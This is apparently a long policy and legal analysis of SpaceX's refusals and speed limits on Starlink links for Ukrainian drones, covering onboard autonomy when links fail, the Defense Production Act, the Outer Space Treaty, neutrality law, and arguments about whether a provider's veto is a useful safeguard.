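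An operator cannot override a drone without a working link, so relying on an operator's override does not settle what the drone should do when the link is lost. Each unit decides that by choosing a fallback. Azov's rule that an operator decides is only the corps's own policy, and it seems to allow exceptions.

Bondar's interviewees said the larger goal was to take soldiers off the battlefield, because Russia has many more of them. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered all of the machines from a distance, so the attack depended more on communications, and people still made every decision.

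### How well onboard guidance works

The most widely quoted figures come from the same CSIS study, in which Bondar reports that automatic navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Crews could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. She also says the success rate rose three- to fourfold, which fits only a starting rate of about 20 per cent. From 10 per cent, the rise would be seven- to eightfold.

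The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, so the percentages are probably estimates by people who use or sell the technology, not results from a controlled trial. The interviewees also had a loose standard of accuracy, expecting a drone to hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a particular point on a vehicle. Still, the improvement is so large that there would be a real effect even if the percentages were considerably exaggerated, and the numbers of drones per target roughly match those success rates.

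It is much less clear how the figures apply to a refused link. Most of the guidance Bondar describes helps at the end of a flight, after a person has found a target. Recognition software worked at about 1 km on average in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions. A Hornet at cruising speed covers 1 km in about half a minute. A drone that loses its link half an hour from its target has to navigate the rest of the way by itself and, if the target can move, find it as well. A success rate for the last kilometre does not show how often it would manage that. Bondar also reports that the technology had trouble with bad weather, camouflage and fast-moving targets.

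In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard who goes by Jack also described existing autonomy as "task-level", such as tracking a target, assisted navigation and guidance in the final approach. Bondar likewise told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that nobody had yet deployed "killer robots" in Ukraine.

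That interview dates from 2025, and the technology has spread quickly. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about one in 200 of the drones it built that year. By 2026, it was reportedly using 10,000 Hornets in three months. Nobody has published a success rate for Hornets that chose their own targets, or said how often crews have let them do so.

Cases in which a link failed suggest that few drones could complete a mission without one. The US Navy's test boats drifted when they lost Starlink, though the Navy may have intended them to stop if that happened. After SpaceX disconnected Russian terminals in February 2026, the Molniya drones that had been attacking supply roads largely disappeared. A communications officer of Ukraine's 59th Brigade, quoted in Free Russia Forum's *After Starlink Shutdown for Russia, Number of Its Recon Drones* (2026), said that some Molniyas had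 worked like "queens", each carrying several FPV drones, dropping them far behind the front and relaying their signals. The officer said that such strikes had practically ceased. Russia would probably have kept sending Molniyas if they had been able to find trucks by themselves.

### A hundred refused missions

A simple calculation shows why this ability matters so much. Suppose that a provider refuses the link for 100 missions, and that a share *a* of the drones can finish alone and will try to. Then

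missions that stop = 100(1 − a)

missions that go on unsupervised = 100a.

Suppose also that operators with a working picture would have called off five of every hundred strikes, because a civilian had appeared or the target was not what it seemed. Such cases do happen. In August 2023, the head of a naval drone mission refused to let the crew attack a tanker. If these cases are equally common among drones that can finish alone, the results are:

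| Share that can finish alone | Missions that stop | Missions that go on unsupervised | Strikes an operator would have called off |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1 | 90 | 10 | 0.5 |
| a = 0.8 | 20 | 80 | 4 |

At a = 0.1, the refusal mostly stops attacks. It prevents about 86 strikes that the operators wanted to carry out and lets through an average of half a strike that they would have stopped, a ratio of about 170 to 1. At a = 0.8, the refusal mostly removes supervision. It prevents 19 strikes and lets through 4, a ratio of less than 5 to 1.

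The five per cent figure is invented, and the true one probably depends on the fallback. Drones that fly on to stored coordinates mostly attack targets like depots, where less can change during a flight. Drones that select their own targets can also make mistakes that no operator would have made. But operators make mistakes too, and a refusal prevents those in every mission it stops.

Bondar's success rate of 70 to 80 per cent describes attacks in which a person usually chose the target, so it cannot be used to set *a* = 0.8. For the Russian drones over the supply roads, *a* seems to have been close to zero. For Ukraine's Hornets, it is unknown. The technology may allow a high value, but a unit's own rules may keep it low.

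After a first refusal, an army can raise the share of its missions that can continue without the provider's link. If it raises that share from 10% to 80%, the provider stops 90 of 100 missions with the first refusal and 20 of 100 with the next.

### Whether refusals push armies towards autonomy

The evidence that armies respond this way is thin. In the following cases, people looked for another way to stay connected. After SpaceX refused service for the Sevastopol raid in 2022, the SSU gave its naval drones more communication channels. After February 2026, Russian units laid cables and set up Wi-Fi antennas. According to The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions*, pro-war bloggers also discussed ways around the whitelist and the use of Chinese satellites, while some soldiers publicly asked for donated equipment.

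One Russian response, the greater use of glide bombs around Zaporizhzhia, did reduce the operator's role. But a person chooses where a glide bomb will land, and Russia had used these bombs heavily before SpaceX cut off its terminals. Russian work on autonomous drones is also too extensive to be a reaction to the cut-off. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), published only two months after the cut-off, covers government policy, training, technology and foreign partnerships.

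Ukraine's first response in October 2026 was similar. On the day the limits began, a defence ministry source said the ministry was checking and using backup communication channels, according to NV's *Ukraine's Defense Ministry contacts U.S., SpaceX and NATO partners over Starlink restrictions* (2026). A drone battalion of the 59th Brigade told Militarnyi that the situation was complex but under control. The interceptor maker Wild Hornets pointed to interest in another satellite company.

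No Ukrainian commander or drone maker appears to have said publicly since then that the limits led them to take the operator out of the decision. This is weak evidence that nobody has done so, because units hide the systems that still work and makers need more than a few weeks to redesign a drone. When SatNews' *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones* (2026) appeared on 12 November, manufacturers had only just learned that the October limits were not a one-off.

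Jamming has almost certainly been a larger cause of autonomy so far than refused links. Both armies jam along the whole front every day, while SpaceX has restricted Ukraine's drones only a few times in four years. Euromaidan Press puts resistance to jamming first among the advantages of AI weapons. Bondar's interviewees also mentioned it, along with the shortage of soldiers and the time it takes to train pilots. A soldier can learn to use a drone with automatic guidance in half an hour to a day, an advantage Ukraine would want even if SpaceX guaranteed its service permanently.

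Drone operators adopted satellite links partly to get around jamming. Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink-enabled drones hitting the rear* (2026) explains that Starlink let Russian operators get past Ukrainian jammers, and reports that Ukraine's Defence Intelligence had found satellite terminals in the wreckage of Shaheds by early summer 2025. The satellite link kept a person in control where jamming blocked radio. A refusal sends the crew back to radio, where jamming gives it a reason to automate. Refusals may therefore indirectly encourage autonomy more than their small number suggests.

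Refusals by satellite providers would encourage a different kind of autonomy than jamming does. A jammer is usually strongest near the target, so a drone needs to guide itself for the last kilometre or so, after a person has chosen what to hit. A provider can cut the link anywhere on the route, and a drone that hunts trucks would then need to find and choose its target alone to complete the mission. Jamming explains most of the autonomy that Ukrainian crews already use, but an army that mainly feared its satellite provider would have more reason to build drones that select their own targets.

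### Cable and relays

An army can also keep the operator in control without a satellite by using a fibre-optic drone. The drone unrolls a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries the video and the commands, so neither a jammer nor a company can block the link. The American Directive 3000.09 does not apply to such drones because it excludes munitions that an operator guides manually by wire. But the cable can snap or snag, its weight reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry, and most spools hold only 10 to 20 km. Fibre can therefore replace radio near the front much more easily than it can replace Starlink on a flight of 150 km.

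Relay aircraft and mesh networks, like the ones Russia used for some Shaheds, reach farther. The army owns every part of them, so no provider can switch them off, but the enemy can still jam the signals or shoot down a relay.

Ukraine's mid-range crews have the fewest substitutes for a satellite link. Their targets are too far away for most cables, and stored coordinates are of little use against the many targets that move. If these crews lose the link and cannot keep a relay in the air, they have to give up the strike or let the drone choose the target.

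## Legal analysis of a provider's power to refuse

SpaceX generally has no legal duty to connect a foreign army. International law mostly binds states, and a business can usually choose its customers. In Cosmos' *Elon Musk's satellites buck convention*, Melissa de Zwart, a space law researcher at the University of Adelaide, calls SpaceX's refusal near Crimea "the sort of commercial decision that anyone is entitled to make".

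The US Communications Act of 1934 requires common carriers, such as traditional telephone companies, to provide service on reasonable request, but this duty does not cover a drone link from a dugout in Ukraine through a ground station in Poland. The Act applies only to communication that begins or ends in the United States. A federal appeals court also ruled in January 2025 that broadband internet is not a common carrier service.

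A government that pays for the service has a contract and can sue if the company breaks it, but how much that helps depends on what the company promised. Under its ordinary US terms, for instance, Starlink promises customers at least a month's notice of seriously unfavourable changes. A speed cap imposed without notice would be hard to reconcile with that promise, unless the company called it a suspension, which needs no notice. Ukraine's military contracts may contain stronger or weaker promises.

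Payment by the US government makes a bigger difference, because the president has powers over American companies that no other customer has.

### Powers to compel service

The Korean War-era Defense Production Act is the most obvious way to make SpaceX serve Ukraine. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president can make a company accept defence orders and put them ahead of its other work, and can allocate services on conditions of their choosing. The president need only judge this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Act's definition of national defence includes military assistance to any foreign nation, so an order could benefit Ukraine's forces.

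The government routinely uses its power to put its own orders first, so the Pentagon's 2023 Starlink contract may carry a priority rating. But a rating only puts a customer ahead of others for something the company already sells. It may not help the government when the company objects to how its service would be used.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examines Defense Secretary Hegseth's threat to use the Act against Anthropic, an AI company that would not let the Pentagon use its model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The government could argue that the model without those restrictions is the same product on different terms, and that the Act lets the president set them. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of what it sells, so the government is demanding a product that does not exist. A federal regulation lets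 companies reject orders for "a service not performed" unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government. But presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and courts are often skeptical when officials find sweeping powers in vague statutes.

SpaceX would have a weaker case than Anthropic on weapons, because it already sells Starshield to armed forces. Its case on territory would be stronger, because on the night of the Sevastopol raid it could have said that it offered no service near Crimea to anyone. The government could have replied that the satellites were already overhead and an engineer only had to change a setting. No court has decided such a case.

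Nobody has reported a president using the Act to make SpaceX connect or disconnect anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes recent uses of the Act, including for vaccines, munitions, minerals and natural gas. However, officials may not need to issue an order. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest court, as observing that the availability of such a power can be enough to get a company to cooperate.

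The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended it to 11 December in a stopgap budget law, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*. It was therefore in force throughout the speed limits that autumn. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act by five years but let the president use the priority powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The president could still declare a national emergency over the war in Ukraine, but would have to do so openly.

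### Powers to forbid service

Section 706 of the Communications Act, headed "War powers of President" in the U.S. Code, deals directly with communications and grants several powers that apply under different conditions. When the United States is engaged in a war, the president can order carriers to give priority to essential messages. The American war against Iran may have met that condition, but the war in Ukraine does not, and SpaceX may not count as a carrier.

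The power to shut down radio stations has a much lower threshold. The president can use it after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency, or "in order to preserve the neutrality of the United States". The president can then close a station or put a government department in control of it, and the government has to pay for using it. The power probably covers SpaceX's satellites, since the United States has jurisdiction over those on its registry. It probably does not cover a terminal in Ukraine, but closing the satellite link would cut the terminal off anyway.

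President Franklin Roosevelt issued an order on the use and control of radio stations on 10 December 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. President Harry Truman revoked it in 1947. No president is known to have used section 706 against Starlink. Doing so would be hard to hide because it would require a public proclamation, unlike the reported White House message about Starshield in October 2026, which was private. A company that disobeys can be fined at most $5,000, about the monthly price of one Starlink connection for an American attack drone. The people responsible could go to prison for a year, or for up to 20 years if they meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation.

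Sanctions are the only government power that SpaceX has publicly connected with a refusal. Musk cited them to explain the lack of service near Crimea. The government can also block exports of equipment by withholding a licence, but nobody has reported it doing so to stop a Ukrainian drone from using Starlink.

### Why weapon use worries an exporter

The United States controls exports with military uses through two lists. The State Department's munitions list covers weapons and many of their parts, and exporters usually need a licence for anything on it. The Commerce Department's list has looser rules and covers many goods that civilians also use. Kevin Wolf advises space companies to check the munitions list first and the Commerce list only if the item is not there. In 2014, after years of campaigning by the satellite industry, the government moved certain commercial communications satellites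 to the Commerce list (SatNews, 2014).

SpaceX has good reason to want its terminals to stay off the munitions list, because it sells them to households around the world and could hardly do so if each sale abroad needed an arms licence.

Many entries on the munitions list cover parts "specially designed" for a weapon. The definition in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, can include any part for use in or with a military item, such as an attack drone. An ordinary Starlink Mini should fall outside the definition even when mounted on a Hornet, because the definition excludes a part that is essentially the same as an unlisted product already in production. A note in the regulations, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, adds that a product's intended military or civilian use after export does not by itself decide its status.

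The risk is greater if SpaceX changes a terminal to suit a drone, or helps a customer attach one. The arms rules also cover "defense services", which include helping foreigners design or use weapons, so an engineer who advised a Ukrainian brigade on fitting terminals to its drones might need the State Department's approval. SpaceX limits its after-sales support to ordinary commercial service, which is a sensible precaution.

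The company's fear of arms rules is therefore reasonable when its own engineers are involved, but much less so when soldiers attach unmodified terminals themselves. It also does little to explain limits based on location or speed, since flying a terminal from Kherson towards Crimea does not change whether it counts as a weapon part.

### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments answer for private companies in space to an unusual degree. Under Article VI, states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space" (quoted in Heise's *Who is allowed to launch satellites*). This includes the activities of companies, which the appropriate state must authorise and continually supervise. The rule was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep private companies out of space, and the United States, which wanted to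 let them in.

Musk does not have sole legal control of Starlink, since the United States licenses the network and has a duty to supervise it. The British entrepreneur and peer Martha Lane Fox, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), said that control "rests solely with Musk", which may describe how SpaceX works in practice. Just Security's *The Outer Space Treaty and Promoting Responsible Use of Space* found it unclear whether the US government had given Starlink any guidance on its military use in Ukraine.

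Lawyers disagree about how far this responsibility extends. Tara Brown, a military professor at the US Naval War College, gives the broadest answer in *Ukraine Symposium* (2022), published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point. She sets out three readings of "national activities". The term could cover everything a state's nationals do in space, only activities for which the state counts as a launching state, or only activities within its jurisdiction, which it has the means to control. Brown rejects the second reading because it confuses Article VI with a separate rule on liability for damage, and takes a position between the other two. She argues that a government should not have to answer for a lone hacker, but that the activities of a company like SpaceX count because it cannot operate without a licence. In her view, the state is responsible for such a company's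 acts and omissions as if they were the state's own.

Her best argument is that the treaty would otherwise fail at its purpose, because a government could have a company do what the government itself may not do, and then deny any connection.

A narrower reading would hold the government responsible for supervising SpaceX properly, but would not treat every decision by the company as an act of the United States. The wording gives this reading some support, because the separate duty to supervise would add little if each private act already counted as the state's own. It is also debatable whether refusing a customer is an activity "in outer space", since the satellites carry the signal but the company refuses service by changing an account or a map on a computer in California.

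Brown's reading fits the history of Article VI better, and the objection about supervision is not decisive, because a state can have both a duty to prevent harm and a duty to answer for it. But this dispute matters less than it may seem, because a state breaks international law only if an act is attributable to it and also breaches one of its obligations. The treaty contains no obligation to provide satellite internet and, as *What Iran’s Starlink Shutdown and Ukraine’s Drone War Reveal About the Next* (2026) notes, does not address the denial of satellite service in a conflict.

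### Neutrality

If SpaceX's acts count as American acts, its help for Ukraine might also put the United States in breach of traditional neutrality law. That law, set out in the Hague Conventions of 1907, forbids a neutral government from supplying war material to either side but lets its private companies trade with both. The Lieber Institute's *The Russia-Ukraine War and the Space Domain* raised the possibility that Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty removes that exception for companies in space, in which case SpaceX's service would count as American government support.

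Brown thinks not, because communications have their own exception. Under Article 8 of Hague Convention V, a neutral state need not stop a country at war from using telegraph or telephone cables or wireless equipment, whether these belong to the neutral state, companies or private individuals. So the exception would cover Starlink even if Article VI made it an American government network. This is a strong answer if a rule written for telegraphs extends to satellites that steer drones. Raoul Cardellini Leipertz, in the Lieber Institute's *From Imagery to Targeting* (2026), warns that the extension is not automatic, though his main doubts concern satellite images.

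Article 9 of the same convention is more awkward for SpaceX. A neutral state that restricts such communications must treat both sides alike and make sure that companies do the same. SpaceX has served Ukraine for years and cut off Russian forces in February 2026. The usual defence is qualified neutrality, the view that a neutral state may favour the victim of aggression. The Pentagon's law of war manual accepts this view, but scholars disagree about its limits, partly because Russia vetoed the UN Security Council's attempt to condemn the invasion.

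Helping one side does not by itself make a country a party to the war. Brown argued in 2022 that Starlink was too far removed from the fighting to have that effect, because SpaceX provided it as a general, continuing service and not for any particular attack. The argument is weaker for a mid-range drone, whose operator uses the link to choose a truck and hit it. It would be weaker still if SpaceX decided whether to provide a connection for each raid. A company that wants to stay out of a war is legally safer with general rules than with case-by-case approval.

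Musk's fear that providing a connection for the Sevastopol raid would make SpaceX "complicit" in an act of war therefore had some merit, since Ukraine was asking for coverage for one specific attack. But private companies do not become parties to wars between states, and the telecommunications exception would have given the United States a good defence.

### When satellites and engineers become targets

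Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an army may attack an object only if the object makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage. A satellite that carries a drone's video and commands clearly meets the first condition. A Russian foreign ministry official said in 2022 that commercial satellites could be "legitimate" targets, according to Axios' *Commercial satellites are the next front in space war* (2022). Stanford Law School's *How Silicon Valley’s Satellites Can Be Targeted* (2025) concludes that Russia could in some circumstances lawfully disable or destroy the Starlink satellites that help Ukrainian forces.

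The second half is harder to meet. As Cardellini Leipertz points out, destroying one satellite in a large constellation may bring little or no advantage, because others take over its work. Destroying enough satellites to gain an advantage would affect civilians in many countries, and the attacker has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain. In his view, losing an internet connection does not count as harm for this purpose, but deaths that foreseeably follow from it do. The attacker also has to choose a narrower method if one is feasible, so jamming signals around a fuel depot is much easier to justify than scattering shrapnel in orbit.

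Some scholars blame this danger on the armies that use commercial satellites. David Koplow, an American law professor, argued in a 2022 article that the United States violates the law of war by mixing military and civilian uses in space, since a country should keep military targets away from its civilians as far as it can. Beaulieu (2023), in a Duke University law school thesis, replies that other states have apparently accepted Ukraine's use of Starlink, and that what states do and accept helps shape the law. Koplow's concern for civilians is sound, but the duty to separate applies only as far as is feasible, and in 2022 Ukraine had no military constellation to use instead.

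Under the separate rules for people, civilians may not lawfully be targeted except while they directly participate in the fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross asks whether an act is likely to cause enough harm, whether it does so directly, and whether the person means to help one side against the other. The United States uses a broader definition. An engineer who keeps Starlink running for everyone remains protected, but one who switched on coverage for a particular raid, knowing its target, would come much closer to direct participation. De Zwart says that Musk himself "is not targetable".

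### Who answers for a refusal

Outside space law, a private company's act generally counts as the state's only if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control" over the particular conduct, which is hard to prove. The table compares this rule with the two readings of Article VI.

| Who limited the service | Ordinary rule | Brown's reading of Article VI | Narrower reading of Article VI |
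|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | Not the state's act | The state's act | The state answers only for poor supervision |
| The company, at a government's request | The state's act if the company followed an instruction | The state's act | Same as the ordinary rule |
| Unknown | Not the state's act without proof | The state's act | The state answers only for poor supervision |

Musk describes the Crimea refusal as his own decision. If so, under the ordinary rule it was not an act of the United States, though on Brown's reading it would be. Either way, the United States probably broke no law, since it had not promised Ukraine a connection there. That could change if SpaceX cut off a service the United States had agreed to provide. Ukraine could then complain to Washington about a broken promise and, on Brown's reading, Washington could not excuse itself by blaming the company.

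During the 2026 war with Iran, the American satellite imaging company Planet delayed its images of the region by 96 hours, then by 14 days, and finally, at the US government's request, withheld them indefinitely. Its competitor Vantor said that it had set its own limits independently. Customers of both companies lost access to images, but only Planet's final restriction is plausibly the government's act under the ordinary rule. Even that is uncertain, because a request that a company may freely decline is not quite an instruction.

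If the reported White House order of October 2026 is genuine, the speed limit on Ukraine's drones was an act of the United States, whether or not the president approved it. A state is responsible for what its officials do in their official role, even when they exceed their authority. The limit may still have been lawful. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that cutting off economic aid and trade did not amount to illegal intervention. Slowing a military service to put pressure on Kyiv would probably fall under the same principle, unless an agreement with Ukraine prohibited it.

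An informal request also suits both the government and the company. Starlink's ordinary terms let it suspend service when a government agency asks, so the company has a defence against its customer. The government avoids the proclamation required by section 706 and the formal order required by the Defense Production Act, so there would be no official document for anyone to challenge.

The choice between the rules matters most when nobody knows who imposed a limit. Ukraine cannot use anonymous press reports to prove that the United States instructed SpaceX, so under the ordinary rule the October and November limits remain SpaceX's acts. On Brown's reading, Ukraine would not need to find out who gave the order, because the United States is responsible for SpaceX's acts either way. Even the narrower reading is a problem for the United States, because Hegseth and Rubio both said that such decisions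 were up to SpaceX. A government is hardly exercising continuing supervision if it leaves a company free to slow an ally's air defences and cannot say whether the company did so.

Cardellini Leipertz argues that states should not leave such choices to companies alone, and suggests writing them into licences, emergency powers or formal government orders. American law already allows orders limiting what licensed imaging satellites may do during a crisis. In May 2024, the Office of Senator Warren (2024) mentioned a letter to the Pentagon about whether it needed new legislation to guarantee access to satellites, but Congress does not appear to have passed any.

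Ukraine would also struggle to find a court to hear its claim. According to CEPA's *Should Elon Musk Decide Who Wins Wars?*, there is no clear way to bring a lawsuit or enforce a claim under space law. The Outer Space Treaty has no court of its own, and the United States withdrew its general consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice during the Nicaragua dispute. Ukraine can protest to Washington, but it has reason to be careful about accusing the United States of breaking the law because it depends on American weapons and intelligence.

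## Arguments for and against a company's veto as a safeguard

A company can have the legal right to refuse a connection but judge poorly when to use it. A provider's veto is a safeguard only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Most published arguments about whether it does date from the dispute over Musk's refusal to provide a connection near Crimea in 2022, and the events of 2026 make some of them look stronger and others weaker.

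### A second party's consent

The general argument for a veto is simple:

1. Armies sometimes order reckless or unlawful strikes.
2. Fewer strikes go ahead if a second party also has to consent.
3. So a provider that can refuse will prevent some reckless or unlawful strikes.

This is probably true, but the provider will also prevent some strikes that were lawful and useful. Let r be the share of strikes that are reckless. Suppose the provider blocks a fraction b of the reckless strikes and a fraction s of the sound ones. If a reckless strike does harm H on average and a sound one does good G, the veto does more good than harm only if

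b / s > ((1 − r) / r) × (G / H).

If five strikes in a hundred are reckless, and a reckless strike does as much harm as a sound one does good, a veto does more good than harm only if the provider is more than 19 times as likely to block a reckless strike as a sound one. A speed cap blocks both at the same rate, so it would do more good than harm only if a reckless strike did more than 19 times as much harm as a sound one did good.

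The numbers are invented, but they show that a defender of the veto has to argue that the provider is good at telling strikes apart, that the army is unusually reckless, or that the harm at stake is enormous. If an army is fighting a war of aggression, its successful strikes arguably do no good, so G is zero and even a crude cut-off passes. That may be why so few of Musk's critics objected when SpaceX disconnected Russian forces in February 2026.

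### The fear of escalation

Musk's own defence relies on enormous harm. "We will not enable escalation of conflict that may lead to WW3," he wrote in February 2023, in a post quoted by Fortune (2023). He was worried about long-range drone strikes inside Russia, and he had reasoned similarly about Crimea five months earlier:

1. A successful attack on the fleet at Sevastopol might lead Russia to use nuclear weapons.
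2. Refusing the connection would prevent the attack.
3. Even a small chance of nuclear war outweighs the military gain.
4. So SpaceX should refuse.

The argument for a veto can hold even if a nuclear response is unlikely. If the raid raised the chance of a nuclear strike by one in a thousand, and such a strike would kill 200,000 people, the raid would add 200 expected deaths. Critics reply that Russia often makes nuclear threats and has not carried them out, as The Independent pointed out. That record is good evidence against the view that a nuclear response is probable, but it hardly affects an estimate of one in a thousand.

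Musk seems to have overestimated how much damage the attack could do. He wrote that Ukraine's obvious intent was "to sink most of the Russian fleet at anchor" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Only five boats were still on their way when they lost contact, so they could have hit five ships at most. The refusal delayed an attack on Sevastopol by only six weeks. Giving way to a nuclear threat also risks encouraging the government that made it to make more.

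*Elon Musk's Refusal to Advance War Raises Questions Around Private Tech*, from America's Future, treats the nuclear danger as serious but says it is hard to know how the world would look if Musk had agreed. His refusal may have been a defensible precaution given what he believed that night, but nobody has shown that it prevented an escalation.

### The right to take no part in killing

Another defence, which does not depend on the veto's consequences, is that nobody should have to help kill people. On this view, carrying the signal that steers a weapon counts as helping, so a company may refuse to carry it. Musk appealed to this idea when he said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit. McGlynn (2023), who is otherwise critical of Musk's power, accepts that the decision was his right as a private individual and Starlink's owner.

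SpaceX is an unusual conscientious objector, however, because it sells Starshield to armed forces and connected American attack drones over Iran while asking for a higher price. It could still object to particular killings, as a soldier may fight willingly in a war but refuse one order. It should then be able to explain which killings it objects to, but it does not do so in its published terms.

The timing of a veto also matters. A company may refuse to serve an army at the start, when the army can still look for another supplier, but it should not cut off service once the army relies on it. In October 2026 SpaceX's network began disconnecting Ukrainian drones without notice, after crews had come to depend on it. The Crimea case is less clear, because Musk says SpaceX had never promised coverage there.

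It is also uncertain whose conscience should decide. If people at SpaceX have a right not to take part in killing, an engineer who believes that cutting off Ukrainian soldiers will get them killed has as good a claim as Musk. Even if the company has such a right, it would have it whether refusing saved lives or led to more deaths, so the right is no reason to think that its refusals will make anyone safer.

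### An owner nobody elected

Critics of the veto often begin with democracy. The Bulwark's *Elon Musk's Ukraine Delusions* objects that Musk decided for himself what counted as escalation, and asks who voted him into such a position. The argument is roughly this:

1. People whom the public can remove should make the decisions about force in war.
2. The public cannot remove Musk.
3. So Musk should not have a veto.

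The first premise is too broad. Voters in most countries do not elect judges or the officers who call off strikes. People accept these officials' power because the officials follow known rules, give reasons and answer to someone who can overrule them. Musk has explained some of his refusals, but they follow no clear published rules and Ukraine has no reliable way to appeal them, so the objection still holds in a narrower form.

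Moving the decision to the White House would satisfy American voters more than Ukrainians, who elected neither Musk nor Trump and would suffer most of the harm from a mistake. Europeans who pay for the service also have little say. Poland had supplied 29,500 terminals, according to Mukhina (2026) in *SpaceX restricts Starlink for Ukraine's troops*, but its foreign minister still had to complain to Musk in public.

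Dependence also affects how people talk to a supplier, because a minister can rarely risk criticising someone who might make things worse. On the first evening of the October limits, former defence minister Fedorov called full speed critical for Ukraine's defence and in the same post thanked Musk and hoped for his "continued support" (Meduza's *Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the U.S. government* (2026)).

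McGlynn thinks the anger at Musk should be directed at governments for leaving Ukraine dependent "on the whims of one man". A wiser owner wouldn't solve that problem, because the next one might have worse judgment.

### Business and political interests

A check on force should be impartial, but Musk has a lot to gain or lose from the war. The Independent reports that Tesla, his car company, began buying aluminium from a Russian company in 2020, though it says it is hard to say what he stood to lose. Nobody has connected the purchases with his decision about Crimea, so they are weak evidence of a motive.

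Other interests bear more directly on the decision. According to Bremmer, Musk worried that Russia would target Starlink and him personally. The Pentagon is Starshield's biggest customer, which gives SpaceX a reason to please the American government. In October 2026, around the time Ukraine's terminals slowed down, Musk suggested that it was time for Zelensky to go.

When a company has a stake in a decision, outsiders cannot tell whether that stake decided it. Musk could have feared for his satellites and also been right about the nuclear danger, and commanders have interests of their own, including promotion. Musk has given reasons for both the Crimea refusal and the October limits, but outsiders cannot check them against SpaceX's records, and Ukrainian officials dispute his explanation for October, the Associated Press reported. A judge with a stake in a case normally steps aside to avoid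 this problem, but SpaceX cannot, because somebody has to set the limits of its network.

### Lives on the defending side

Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Zelensky, said that by refusing service near Crimea, Musk had allowed the Russian fleet to fire Kalibr cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, and that civilians and children were dying as a result (Cosmos). He assumed that the raid would have disabled ships that later fired missiles, and that Russia could not have fired as many from elsewhere.

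Both assumptions are uncertain. The early boats were unreliable, and Russia also launches cruise missiles from aircraft and submarines. But the fleet gained six weeks, and during that time, on 10 October 2022, Russia began its mass missile attacks on Ukraine's power system. The refusal may well have led to Ukrainian deaths, though nobody can say how many. A defender of the refusal would also count the Russian sailors the raid might have killed, even though they were lawful targets.

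The argument is much stronger when applied to the speed limits of 2026. A pilot can hardly use an interceptor drone for a reckless attack on a distant city. In the inequality above, r is therefore close to zero, and blocking interceptors prevents almost no harm. The limits almost certainly led to more deaths, though Russia's growing use of jet drones makes it difficult to say how many.

### Deciding without seeing the target

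To judge a strike, a person needs to know what the target is, who is near it and what will happen if it survives. The provider can see none of this through its controls, so its refusals would seem to be almost unrelated to a strike's merits.

Sevastopol is a partial exception. Musk knew roughly what the target was, because Ukraine had to ask him for coverage. A provider could learn more by requiring such a request for every mission. But it would then be approving individual attacks, which brings it closer to taking part in the war, and its staff would hold a list of targets that Russia would want to steal. A provider that doesn't require these requests avoids both problems but has to use crude limits.

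In 2025, Microsoft investigated an Israeli military customer without reading the customer's files. It reviewed its own financial records and internal messages, and relied on journalists for much of the other evidence. This approach can work for a surveillance programme that runs for months, but it is far too slow to stop a drone with 20 minutes left to fly.

### The company as its government's channel

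Both sides usually treat SpaceX as an independent party. On another view, it is mainly a channel through which the American government controls its allies. The reasoning goes:

1. The United States can put heavy pressure on SpaceX through law, licences and contracts.
2. It has reasons to restrain Ukraine, and reportedly used the network to do so in October 2026.
3. So what looks like a company's veto is largely Washington's.

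Musk's claim that the military and "ultimately POTUS" decide any limits on Starshield supports this view, as does the reported White House order. NV analysed the October limits as part of Trump's pressure on Kyiv. *Starlink in Ukraine* (2026), an America 2.0 web page that tracks the evidence, reports that Zelensky blamed both SpaceX and the United States on the first day but said he did not know whether "somebody pushed" Musk.

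On 22 October, Trump said Starlink was working without restrictions again. Meduza's *Starlink speed restrictions remain in place in Ukraine despite Trump's claim* (2026) cites Wall Street Journal sources who said Trump had spoken to Musk personally. Full speed returned two days later. CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* (2026) reports that Musk said the same day that SpaceX had slowed the service itself. The president may be able to get a limit lifted by asking, although the delay suggests that he could not simply order it.

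The link is better described as needing consent from both SpaceX and the American government, either of which can refuse, than as a channel SpaceX opens whenever Washington wants. In the summer of 2026, by Zelensky's account, Trump agreed to Starlink service for drones over Russia and Musk did not. In 2022, American officials declined to press SpaceX at all.

Letting both SpaceX and the government block missions makes the service less reliable than if only one of them could. If SpaceX refuses a share p of missions and the government independently blocks a share q, then (1 − p)(1 − q) of missions keep their link. If p and q are both 10 per cent, 81 per cent of missions keep it. The arrangement also lets each party blame the other, as both did in October.

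Neither party's refusal does much to restrain the United States. No public account describes SpaceX refusing to connect an American drone because of its target. For now, the veto mostly restrains armies that have no power over the company.

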